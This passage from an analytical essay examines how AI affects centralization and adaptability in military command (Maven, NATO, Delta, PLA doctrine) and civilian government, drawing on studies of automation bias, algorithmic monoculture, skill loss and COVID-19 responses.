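The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. It has since grown into the Maven Smart System, a command platform built by Palantir that combines data, displays it on a map and identifies targets. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a program of record, with a regular line in the budget. His memo made AI-enabled decision-making the "cornerstone" of the plan to connect every American sensor, weapon and commander, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026).

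Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official's speech reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Every American combatant command was already using it in March, according to *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all of its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

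The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had also replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Emelia Probasco, a former naval officer who studies Maven at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that it had succeeded because it had very little structure, and wondered whether its new status would stifle innovation. Maven's recent shift from exploration towards exploitation illustrates the trade-off March described between the two.

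The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in September that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the campaign against Iran, according to Harper. That is about 340 a day. At ten minutes per target, checking them would take 57 hours of work a day, more than any general could do alone. An army working at this pace has to let more people approve strikes, accept shorter checks, or hand some of the checking to software. Speed therefore does not automatically centralise decisions. But the group that shares them may still be small. Probasco's 2024 study of the 18th Airborne Corps found that about 20 people using Maven could match a targeting staff of roughly 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

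The Pentagon's AI strategy has both centralizing and decentralizing elements. In a January 2026 memo, the Department of War (2026), the administration's current name for the Pentagon, gave its central AI office the power to release any department data to cleared users who have a valid purpose. Anyone who refuses the office's request for data must justify the refusal within seven days. But the memo also includes the heading "Competition > Centralized Planning" and calls for small teams to test AI with the soldiers who will use it. One of its projects is to develop AI agents for everything from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. The memo does not specify which rank may approve what.

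A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that an information-sharing platform and a command platform are "two fundamentally different things", and that Maven's new status could in theory turn it from the first into the second. Outsiders may struggle to tell if that happens. In *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) reported in November that in autumn 2026 the Pentagon renamed the responsible office the Super Intelligence Office, removed most of its leaders from its website and declined to confirm who was running Maven.

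### NATO and the colonels

NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025, six months after setting out its requirements, one of the fastest purchases in its history. According to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), the announcement by the alliance's technology agency, the system is meant to combine intelligence, support targeting and planning, and speed up decisions.

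The system reached its initial operating capability in 2026. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* reports that by 30 November it was open to everyone in Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations, and that the alliance expected to extend it further. Colonel Arnel David, who leads the rollout, said that generals and admirals support it and that resistance comes from officers of about his own rank who would rather keep using PowerPoint.

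David treats this as a habit to overcome, and he may be right. But colonels and their staffs also assemble and interpret reports before a general sees them. A shared platform could let generals skip that step, a military example of what Flannery calls linearization, in which higher controls bypass lower ones. Some of the lost work would be unneeded slide-making, but skipping the step might also remove an experienced officer's chance to notice that a report makes no sense.

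All 32 NATO members have access to the alliance's Maven system, but each government still decides what its forces may do, so sharing a system doesn't necessarily mean having a single decision-maker. Some members also want their own tools. The French army developed a language model for staff officers, called Berthier, and planned to test its AI-assisted command in a NATO exercise in June 2026 (Ruitenberg, 2026, *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise*).

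### China's "intelligentized" warfare

Chinese military writers expect warfare to shift from "informationized", which depends on networks, to "intelligentized", which depends on AI. China's 2019 defence white paper said that intelligent warfare was on the horizon. In 2021, according to the Pentagon's annual reports on China, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) began discussing "multi-domain precision warfare", in which a network uses big data and AI to find weak points in an enemy's system and then directs forces of every kind against them.

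The PLA has more reasons than Western armies to use such a network for central control. Political officers and Communist Party committees share authority with its commanders. Its own newspapers have complained for years about officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions or handle surprises. Leaders who doubt their officers' judgement could train them better or send them AI-generated instructions. Doubts about officers' loyalty may also encourage central control. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior generals, including the country's second-ranking uniformed officer.

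This is an inference from institutions and doctrine. China publishes no equivalent of Maven's user numbers, so it is hard to say how much of the concept units were using in late 2026. A shared map could also help a junior officer in the PLA, and some Chinese writers want more initiative at lower levels. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) identifies how each side spreads the technology as the clearest difference between them. China uses state-directed projects and procurement to turn civilian AI into military capability and then expand its use. The United States is trying to spread AI across a defence establishment with many separate parts and no comparable political control.

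### Ukraine's shared map and local shopping

Ukrainian volunteers began building the Delta system after Russia's first invasion in 2014. It combines reports from drones, satellites and soldiers on a live map. Ukraine has linked it to an unusual weapons-buying system that lets combat units choose much of their own equipment.

A Ukrainian unit uploads video of a hit, receives points once officials verify it, and spends them on Brave1 Market, an online catalogue of more than 800 products. The unit orders directly from the manufacturer, and the state pays and arranges delivery. Units have ordered over half a million drones this way, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*. Brigades can also spend an allocated budget through the ministry's ordering platform, DOT-Chain Defence. By early 2026, 186 combat brigades had access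 to the platform, with 12 billion hryvnias to spend in the first quarter (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The military will receive UAH 12 billion to order equipment*).

Orders take nine days on average to arrive. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine justifies the arrangement in *Combat brigades received 500,000 items* by saying that soldiers need drones suited to their own sector. Russian jamming on one part of the front may defeat a radio-controlled model that still works fifty kilometres away. The unit there finds this out first, and it can change its next order without persuading anyone in Kyiv that the old model has failed. This supports adaptive capacity because the people who notice the problem can also drop the old response and try a new one.

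This is still only partial decentralization. About 95 per cent of drone units use the points system, but it supplements ordinary state supply rather than replacing it (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front*). In May 2026 the defence minister said the state was also expanding centralised supply (LB.ua (2026)). The government also decides how many points each target is worth. In 2025 it raised the reward for killing an infantryman from six points to twelve, which gave hundreds of crews a reason to change targets without being ordered to. Scoring could also distort their choices, since a unit may go short of drones if its work is useful but produces nothing to film.

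On 24 November 2026 the German and Ukrainian defence ministers signed a letter of intent that will make Germany the first country to receive Delta. Germany will be able to adapt the system to its own forces but will not get Ukraine's combat data (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine's DELTA* (2026)). A Ukrainian official said that other countries are on a waiting list, with the first due to receive the system in 2027 (Allison's *Countries on waiting list for Ukraine's Delta battle system* (2026)). If these armies adopt Delta without the freedom to choose equipment, they will be able to pool information but will lack the part of Ukraine's system that lets units adapt.

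### Does rivalry drive adoption?

Officials present military AI as a way to compete with rival states. Feinberg wrote that Maven would help American forces "detect, deter, and dominate our adversaries" (Free Malaysia Today, *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, 2026). In its strategy, the Department of War calls military AI a race and says the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In the earlier game between two states, the department is claiming that B, the loss from falling behind, is greater than C, the harm leaders see in the change itself. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, think that Washington and Beijing each fear that restraint would help the other side, even though their officials discussed AI risks in May 2026.

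Such statements are weak evidence on their own, because naming an enemy helps officials get money from a legislature. Despite the rhetoric, AI accounts for a small share of both countries' defence budgets. Scharre told Rodriguez that it takes up only about 1 per cent of the American budget, so he rejects the term "arms race". Georgetown University researchers estimated in 2021 that the PLA was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI, also about 1 per cent of its official budget. The ceiling on Maven's main contract, nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, is tiny beside annual American defence spending of more than $800 billion.

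Scharre thinks armed forces are really competing over who can reorganise to make good use of AI, and that getting a technology first matters less than working out what to do with it. Horowitz similarly argues that organisational change, as well as cost, limits who adopts a new method. Rivalry can therefore be intense even when spending is low, since software is cheap to copy and the difficulty of reorganising does not appear in a budget.

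The timing of adoption suggests several causes. Maven's users doubled during a war with Iran, which was hardly a rival in AI command. The commanders using it wanted more targets faster, and would have wanted them even if China had no AI. Germany is copying a partner whose system works in a real war. The case for emulation is stronger between the United States and China, because China's multi-domain concept closely resembles the American plan to connect every sensor and weapon, and appeared a few years after it. But the PLA also plans to disrupt that American network, which is a way of offsetting it rather than emulating it.

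Rivalry explains the adoption of AI in command better than it explains the spread of surveillance cameras. It is much less clear that rivalry spreads centralization. FPRI argues that the United States could get ahead of China by learning and replacing failed systems faster, without matching China's state mobilisation. The system most widely admired abroad in late 2026 also belongs to an army that lets brigades choose their own drones.

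Rivalry is most likely to change who makes military decisions by pushing armies to act faster. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how his country should respond if its competitors handed decisions to machines that decided faster but badly. An army facing such competitors might have to do the same, even if its officers thought it unwise. Humans would then set general rules, and machines, rather than generals or platoons, would make the individual decisions. Scharre expects this change to take decades and hopes that armies will keep humans in control, but he says he does not know how anyone could limit the speed of war.

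### How people use a machine's advice

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly, affects who makes a decision in practice. If a lieutenant approves everything the software proposes, whoever chose its data and settings is effectively making the decisions.

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), Ericka Rovira and colleagues had 18 people match weapons to targets with the help of software that was sometimes wrong. Correct advice made them faster. When software that was usually right made an error, accuracy fell more if it had recommended an action than if it had only provided information. This suggests that using software to propose actions is riskier than using it to fuse information, and that more reliable software may leave people less prepared for its rare errors.

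*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports a much larger experiment. About 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. This pattern is worrying for an army that gives 50,000 people a new tool within nine months.

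Neither experiment shows how trained officers behave under fire, but real cases give some idea. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both airmen. The battery's software had classified the jet as a missile, and the operators, who had very little time, believed it. They also lacked some of their communications equipment, so they could not easily check their screen against the wider picture at headquarters. Their independence made the mistake more likely, which is a reason not to prefer local decisions in every case.

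In 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that during the war in Gaza they sometimes spent about 20 seconds reviewing a target that an AI system had recommended. The Israeli military disputed this account and said that analysts examined each target independently. If the officers were right, human approval did little to check the system's recommendations.

Exercises with AI planning tools have produced more encouraging results. In a 2025 US Air Force experiment, staff took about 16 minutes to produce three possible plans, while software produced ten in about eight seconds, though a general describing the results said that not all of them were workable. In a later round, the Air Force judged 97 per cent of the best software's plans to be workable, compared with 48 per cent of those by human staff. The problems were defined, the forces were known, and the Air Force scored the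 plans itself. The results show that software can quickly widen the choice of responses, but recognising that the situation has changed in a way its makers never imagined is a harder test.

### Prediction and judgment

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay's *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) argues that AI makes people more important in war. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in an image is a missile launcher. Judgment means deciding what matters and how much. They argue that current AI makes prediction easier, which makes the other three parts more valuable.

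A small calculation shows the division. Suppose software gives a probability *p* that a vehicle is a launcher and not an ambulance. If destroying a launcher is worth 1 and destroying an ambulance costs *k*, a strike is worthwhile only when:

p > k / (1 + k)

The software's confidence, *p*, must exceed 90 per cent when *k* is 9, but only 50 per cent when *k* is 1. More data can improve *p* but cannot determine *k*, which is a moral and political choice. If headquarters sets *k* once for the whole army, it makes part of every later decision in advance. Captains keep some of the judgment if headquarters sets only a minimum and lets them choose a higher value.

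Goldfarb and Lindsay think that automation works best where data are good and the aim is clear, as in much of logistics. In war, usually neither condition holds, because enemies hide and deceive and commanders disagree about aims. Bad incentives within an organization can also ruin its data. Scharre told Rodriguez about VRYAN, a 1980s Soviet system meant to predict a surprise American attack. KGB officers had to keep sending it reports, so they sent worthless ones.

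Lindsay restated the argument in an essay in Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues' *Myth, Power, and Agency* (2025) and added that human judgment in war includes rage, pride and revenge as well as careful choice. Relying more on judgment is therefore not always beneficial.

The argument also predates the AI agents that the Pentagon now wants for planning campaigns. Any plan such a system writes already involves a tradeoff between speed and casualties, even if nobody asked for one, so the line between prediction and judgment is less clear than it was in 2022. A commander can still reject the plan, but automation bias makes that less likely. Even if judgment becomes more important, more people will not necessarily exercise it. A small headquarters staff might make all the judgments while everyone else supplies data.

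### Links and data centres as targets

An army that relies on distant computers to make decisions gives its enemy something new to attack. About an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. Lindsay notes in the essay for Csernatoni and colleagues that jamming of the Starlink satellite service later made it harder for Ukrainian drone crews to hit Russian tanks. In December 2022, Ukraine's cyber-defence agency warned that attackers were sending malicious messages to Delta's users.

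Data centres are large and hard to hide. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe cyberattacks and even missile strikes on them as a way for states to stop a rival's bid for AI dominance. They are writing about the training of very advanced AI, but an enemy at war would have at least as much reason to attack the computers that run a command system. They also call AI in command and control "increasingly essential" for military strength, so by their account states will come to depend on something their rivals are preparing to sabotage.

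Central approval makes the problem worse. Suppose a strike needs three working links, one to send the video, one to reach the computer and one to return the approval. If each works 90 per cent of the time, all three work only 73 per cent of the time. If jamming cuts each to 50 per cent, the figure falls to about 13 per cent.

Dependence on a supplier can cause trouble even when no enemy is involved. In September 2026 the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Its plan to do so within weeks suggests that armed forces can replace a model, at least when they are not under attack.

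Engineers can disperse much of this infrastructure. In 2023 the Ukrainian government allowed Delta's cloud components to be hosted abroad, out of reach of most Russian missiles. The Department of War requires modular designs whose parts other companies can replace, and Harper reports plans to put computers in containers near the front. A smaller model on a laptop could keep finding vehicles in video without a network connection.

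Dispersal has drawbacks. The Pentagon is already short of secure computing power, and many small sites are harder to guard and update than a few large ones. A unit that loses contact will also work from outdated information, with some of the danger that the Patriot crew faced. The extra computers help only if the unit has permission to use them, because a platoon with its own drone and model but no authority to act still has to wait for the link.

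## How AI-run central control could raise or lower a state's ability to adapt

Civilian governments face a choice similar to the army's. They can let one AI system decide for the whole country, or leave the decision to many offices that may each decide less well.

### Ten provinces and one national system

Suppose ten provinces choose their flood defences independently, and each choice has a 20 per cent chance of failing. On average, two provinces flood, and all ten flood together about once in ten million trials. If one national AI system instead chooses for all ten and has a 5 per cent chance of failing, the average falls to 0.5 provinces, but all ten flood together 5 per cent of the time.

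This resembles the case of the ministry that took over ten villages' canals, except that the provinces are also running ten experiments. If each trial independently has a 10 per cent chance of finding a better method, ten trials have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one, compared with 10 per cent for a single national trial.

Which arrangement is better depends partly on how much worse it is for all ten provinces to flood at once than for one to flood. If the damage is ten times as great, the national system is clearly better. It becomes the worse choice only if the damage is more than 40 times as great. That could happen, because a flooded province can't borrow pumps and engineers from its neighbours if they are flooded too.

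Real provinces are also less independent than these. Suppose they all buy software from one company, and a quarter of each province's flood risk comes from a software fault that would hit all ten at once. Two provinces still flood on average, but all ten flood together 5 per cent of the time. The provinces then suffer both the higher losses of separate decisions and the total failures of central control. Shared advice also reduces the number of ideas tested. If five provinces follow the same chatbot's suggestion, the ten trials test only six ideas, and the chance of finding a better method falls to 47 per cent.

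Someone must also recognise a better method when it appears. If one trial in ten is a real improvement, and a tenth of the others look like improvements by luck, nearly half the apparent successes are false. A national statistics office could help to tell the real improvements from the false ones. The national government could run ten pilot schemes itself, with the same 65 per cent chance that at least one is a real improvement, provided it could tolerate nine likely failures.

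### Can AI give the centre the knowledge it lacks?

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known reason to doubt that a central planner could choose well for everyone. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that nobody has all the facts a planner would need, because they are scattered among people who know their own circumstances, such as a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty cargo ships. Prices let these people coordinate. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users use less of it, even if they never learn why. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) adds that in Hayek's view this local knowledge often changes too quickly for a central planner to collect and use it.

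Earlier in the same debate, the economist Oskar Lange had proposed that planners find the right prices by trial and error, raising them after shortages and lowering them after surpluses. Fast computers make that more practical. But Hayek's objection was mainly about what planners know, and AI helps with some kinds of knowledge more than others.

AI helps a central authority most with facts that someone has already recorded. A satellite tracking service now shows where cargo ships are, so shippers have lost part of the advantage they had from knowing this themselves. A centre can also collect scattered information when it knows exactly what to ask for. Elections and auctions do this, as *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) points out, because a vote or a bid is a simple answer to a fixed question.

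Unrecorded knowledge is harder to collect. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) stresses that much of the most valuable knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it without putting it into words. Software could interview thousands of farmers about their soil, but some of what they know would appear only in how they plough, and frightened people may hide what they could say. Nobody can collect knowledge that does not exist yet. For example, somebody has to plant an untried crop in a particular valley to find out whether it will grow there.

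One recent simulation seems to favour computational planning over markets. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a computational planner with two simulated markets in an artificial economy of 150 sectors and 140 firms. The planner had only imperfect information about demand, yet its average welfare loss was 0.10, against 0.31 for the basic market and 0.27 for a more sophisticated one. When fuel supplies failed, the planner left about 8 per cent of essential demand unmet, compared with 78 per cent in the basic market and 67 per cent in the more sophisticated one.

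Fernández Salguero warns that the simulation's design favours the planner. The planner uses a table showing what each industry needs from the others, while the firms do not. In one typical run, about 41 per cent of sectors had no firm. Placing 140 firms at random across 150 sectors would leave about 39 per cent empty, so many of the market's shortages may come from a setup in which no firm could enter an empty sector. The simulation also contains no new products to discover, so it shows little about Hayek's harder cases.

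AI can also make expertise available outside the centre. A district engineer with a good model can get advice that once required a team of specialists in the capital, and she still has local knowledge, such as which embankment leaks. This removes one reason to send the decision to the capital. Easier access to information therefore doesn't by itself settle whether central or local officials should decide.

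### When everyone uses the same algorithm

Algorithmic monoculture, named after the farming practice of growing a single crop, means that many organisations rely on one algorithm to make decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this can make decisions worse on average, even without a crisis. The more common fear is that a shared algorithm improves decisions in normal times but fails badly in a crisis.

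In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank candidates with its own evaluators, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or with a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

Each cell in the table shows the average value of the person a firm hires in a small case of this model. The case uses a standard formula in which a ranking becomes less likely with each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0. The firm's own evaluators rank the best one first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time.

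| | Other firm uses its own evaluators | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluators | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it and get 6.18 when they could have had 6.21. The firm that hires second bears the loss. With a shared ranking, it has to take the candidate the algorithm ranked second, whereas its own evaluators would assess the remaining candidates themselves and might notice a strong one the algorithm had underrated.

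Rival states that centralize against their own interests are in the same kind of trap as these firms. But the loss in the hiring case is only about half of 1 per cent, and it arises because the firms compete for the same people, whereas two provinces that build flood walls take nothing from each other. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the welfare loss in one kind of hiring market and finds no grave risk there.

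Hiring data show that shared software can produce correlated decisions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all screened candidates with software from the company pymetrics. Its models rejected 41.8 per cent of applications. If every rejection were independent and equally likely, only about one in 6,000 people who applied for ten jobs would be rejected from all ten. In fact, 4 per cent were. Some of them may have chosen unsuitable jobs, since every applicant would have passed at least one of the company's models. But in an older experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 applications to large American firms, rejections matched what independent decisions would produce.

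Raghavan now thinks critics have exaggerated the danger. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm leaves as many people unemployed as separate ones would. They also show that a single system can combine the outputs of many algorithms and do better than those algorithms would separately. In their simulations, the combined system performed best, separate algorithms did nearly as well, and a single ordinary algorithm did worst. However, they doubt that anyone would pay to build so many algorithms just to combine them.

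The objection they find most convincing is that a shared system explores too little. They simulate 1,000 people who choose in turn between two options, each picking whichever has the better record so far. If the better option has a run of bad luck early on, people stop choosing it, so its record never recovers. When everyone sees the same record, the whole society makes this mistake. If groups keep separate records, some usually stay with the better option, and society more often collects enough evidence to identify it.

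A central system could avoid this by deliberately trying little-tested options that look slightly worse. Hedden and Raghavan worry that users would refuse, since nobody wants to buy a worse car for the sake of future buyers. A national government has less reason to refuse, because it can use what it learns for decades. Its ministers may still object if a trial fails before an election.

### A flaw in most of the world's websites

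In October 2026, two critical flaws in PHP, a free programming language that runs on web servers, showed how many organisations can share one weakness. PHP's maintainers warned of the flaws on 20 October and released a fix the next day. *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026) cites estimates that more than 70 per cent of websites use PHP.

Governments in several countries took websites down as a precaution. The Straits Times' *Government websites go dark as vulnerabilities in programming language send shudder* (2026) reported that the Dutch cybersecurity agency took its own site offline. Dutch officials also suspended DigiD, which residents use to log in to public websites, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *PHP security flaws force a global reckoning over website shutdowns* (2026), although many other countries reacted less drastically.

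The mass break-in many experts feared had not happened by 26 October. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported more than 50,000 attempts from 70 countries, but no publicly known break-in at a real organisation. One researcher had recorded successful attacks on decoy servers, which he had set up in a way that favoured the attacker. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The case is good evidence of a shared weakness, but not of a mass failure.

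Millions of people each chose PHP for their websites without any government telling them to, so leaving decisions to many people does not guarantee variety. Sharing the software also had an advantage, because one small team could write a fix for everyone. But each operator then had to install it, and Greig reports that roughly half of PHP websites ran old versions that the maintainers no longer repaired. A central administrator with a list of every server could have updated them faster. A country that is going to depend on one piece of software anyway may be safer with somebody in charge of it.

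### Losing skills and depending on suppliers

When software takes over a task, the people who used to do it get less practice. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics where doctors had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without AI, they found at least one growth in 22 per cent of patients, down from 28 per cent before the clinics introduced it. The two groups of patients may have differed in ways the study didn't measure, so the AI may not explain the whole fall.

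People who rely on automation may lose the skills they would need in an emergency. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots could still handle the controls well, but more of them had trouble keeping track of their position or recognising a failed instrument. Similarly, a water official whose pumps run automatically might still know how to open a valve but be slow to realise that a sensor is wrong.

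Staff turnover makes the loss of skill permanent. Officials who once did the job by hand can get back into practice, but their replacements never learned how. If a tenth of an office leaves each year, only about 35 per cent of the original staff remain after ten years. AI could drive a centralization spiral in this way. Regular drills without the software would help, but would make the office somewhat less efficient.

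Provinces that keep their skills may still depend on the same few companies. Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, puts Nvidia's share of the specialised chips used to train large language models at about 92 per cent. Bommasani and colleagues note that eight of the ten largest American federal agencies used the same company's hiring software in 2023. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, argues that a government that buys an advanced model also gets its developer's rules about what the model should do, so elected officials lose some authority to a company. The paper recommends buying from several suppliers. A province with two computer specialists might struggle to switch suppliers, though the Pentagon may be able to do so within weeks.

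Buying AI models from several companies helps less if the models make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. At those levels, averaging three equally accurate models reduces the variance of the error by only 12 to 17 per cent, compared with 67 per cent if their errors were independent.

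Those correlations probably exaggerate the problem. Two perfect forecasters who both gave a coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads would have identical errors on every toss, though neither had made a mistake. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the related point that models may agree because some questions are easy and others hard. A buyer should look for cases where one model is wrong and another is right, since only those show that a second supplier adds protection.

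### Catching up and making discoveries

Frey argues that central control helps a country catch up but hinders it once it reaches the frontier. A country that is behind can see what works elsewhere and direct money and workers towards it. At the frontier nobody knows what will work, so progress depends on many people trying different things.

Frey's main case is the Soviet Union, which put the first satellite and the first person into space but fell behind in computing. The government concentrated much of its microelectronics research in Zelenograd, a planned city near Moscow, and decided centrally what its engineers worked on. In California, by contrast, engineers could leave one company and start another. Frey draws on Hayek, who thought planners could manage standard operations but would struggle when technology was uncertain.

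A Soviet decision connects this argument with competitive emulation. In the late 1960s the government chose to copy IBM's System/360 computers instead of continuing to develop several incompatible designs of its own. This made sense because it gave Soviet users access to a large stock of existing software, but it also committed much of the industry to following an American design that was already several years old.

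Frey sees a similar pattern in Japan, where car workers were 17 per cent more productive than their American counterparts by 1980. About two-thirds of Japanese research spending went on improving production processes, and Japan's growth stalled when software became more important. But Japan was a democracy whose carmakers competed fiercely, so it's a weak example of central control. The Soviet economy also had problems that a central AI system need not share, including heavy military spending and factories that stayed open however badly they performed.

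Governments have also paid for major discoveries. In the early 1960s the American military and space programmes bought nearly all the first integrated circuits, which gave private companies a reason to improve them. Even the Soviet successes in rocketry involved some competition, because the designers worked in rival bureaus that sought state support.

Part of Frey's case about AI is outdated because it relies on earlier language models' low scores on a reasoning test, but the historical argument does not depend on those scores. It suggests that a state copying a rival's proven system may gain from central direction for years, then have trouble changing course when it has nobody left to copy. However, this argument is more about new technology than government, and an administration that invents very little might still notice a failing policy quickly.

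### What a centre can do better

Some problems are too large to observe from one province. Remi Lam and colleagues (2023) trained GraphCast, an AI weather model, on about four decades of data that a European forecasting centre had pooled. It beat that centre's main conventional forecast on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. Grey Nearing and colleagues (2024) found that an AI system could predict extreme river floods five days ahead about as reliably as a leading global system could on the day. It also worked on rivers with no gauges. In such places central officials can know something that local people don't, the reverse of the situation Hayek usually described.

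A centre can also share reserves. Suppose each of the ten provinces needs two pumps in an emergency and has a 20 per cent chance of an emergency in any year. If every province keeps its own, the country needs 20 pumps. If emergencies are independent, a shared stock of ten would be enough in about 99 per cent of years. AI makes sharing cheaper by tracking the pumps and predicting where crews will need them. But if one storm hits all ten provinces, the shared stock can supply only five of them.

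Faster detection is useful only if somebody acts on it. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built a system that let hospitals report new infections directly to Beijing. When an unknown pneumonia appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, local officials kept control of the reports, and the system did not give Beijing the early warning it was designed to provide. On 31 December the Canadian company BlueDot warned its clients of the outbreak after its software found local news reports. Many governments then had several weeks to prepare but used them badly.

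### Centralized and decentralized responses to COVID-19

Dimiter Toshkov and colleagues (2022) compared how quickly European governments announced school closures, national lockdowns and states of emergency in the first weeks of the pandemic. More centralized countries tended to act sooner. So did countries with less effective governments and less social trust, perhaps because governments confident in their health systems thought they could wait. But speed is only part of adaptive capacity, and a fast decision can be wrong.

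Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States had too much central control over testing and too little over buying supplies. In February 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out a faulty test kit, and federal rules stopped most other laboratories from using their own tests until the end of the month. That one mistake left almost the whole country unable to tell how far the virus had spread. South Korea's government also took firm control, but by the end of February it had approved tests from several private companies. A few weeks later, American states were bidding against one another for the same masks and ventilators, which a national buyer could have prevented.

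Local freedom sometimes produced useful experiments. The German city of Jena required masks in shops and on public transport in early April 2020, before most of the country. Timo Mitze and colleagues later estimated that mask rules reduced new infections in German regions by 15 to 75 per cent over 20 days. But the whole country had adopted such rules by the end of April, before anyone could measure the effect properly. Other places were probably right to copy Jena quickly, but they were not yet learning from its results.

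Central coordination can help a state test options and drop those that fail. Britain's RECOVERY trial used the National Health Service to test several COVID-19 drugs at once, enrolling more than 11,000 patients from about 175 hospitals by June 2020. That month it found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third, and that hydroxychloroquine, which doctors around the world were already prescribing, had no benefit. If each hospital had run its own small trial, most would have had too few patients to tell whether the drugs worked.

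These comparisons do not show that either arrangement was generally better, because countries differed in age, wealth and luck, and many changed who was in charge during the pandemic. In a study of 177 countries, Thomas Bollyky and colleagues (2022) found that places where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. China's centralized system kept infections very low for two years, and this success may have made the government slower to see that its restrictions had stopped working.

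### Could rivals compete to be resilient?

If resilience helps a country win, its rivals might copy it. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, argues that accidents will become a normal part of using AI, especially where software acts quickly inside tightly coupled systems. If so, the country that gains most will be the one with the largest benefits after subtracting losses from accidents, which may not be the first to build the most advanced AI.

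In Jackson's illustration, a late starter's accident costs are 5 per cent lower than the leader's. Suppose AI brings each country benefits worth 100 a year and accidents cost the leader 90. The leader then gains 10 a year and the follower 14.5, so a follower that starts three years late overtakes the leader's total gain in under ten years. If accidents cost the leader 102, it loses 2 a year while the follower gains 3.1.

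The result depends heavily on accidents costing nearly as much as AI earns. If they cost only 10, the same follower would need more than 500 years to catch up. Jackson treats high costs as one possible future and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

The measures Jackson recommends include keeping manual ways to run power and water systems, limiting how fast AI agents can act, and letting a data centre shut down one misbehaving system without switching off the rest. A government that copied these measures from a rival would be protecting itself against correlated failure. They threaten nobody, so a country could adopt them without frightening its neighbours, whereas buying missiles might.

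Governments are not yet competing in this way. Jackson finds that the American, Chinese and European strategies all discuss AI risks, but none treats managing them as a source of national advantage. Resilience is also harder for other countries to admire than a new weapon, because a successful safeguard prevents accidents and so leaves little to see. Some of the benefits also go to others. A company that secures its network also protects its customers, so each company has a reason to wait for the rest to act.

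Fear of a rival can still overcome these obstacles. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Sweden revived its Cold War civil defence system, and in 2018 it sent every household advice on coping with a crisis or war. Sweden was responding to a threat, though, rather than copying Russia's resilience.

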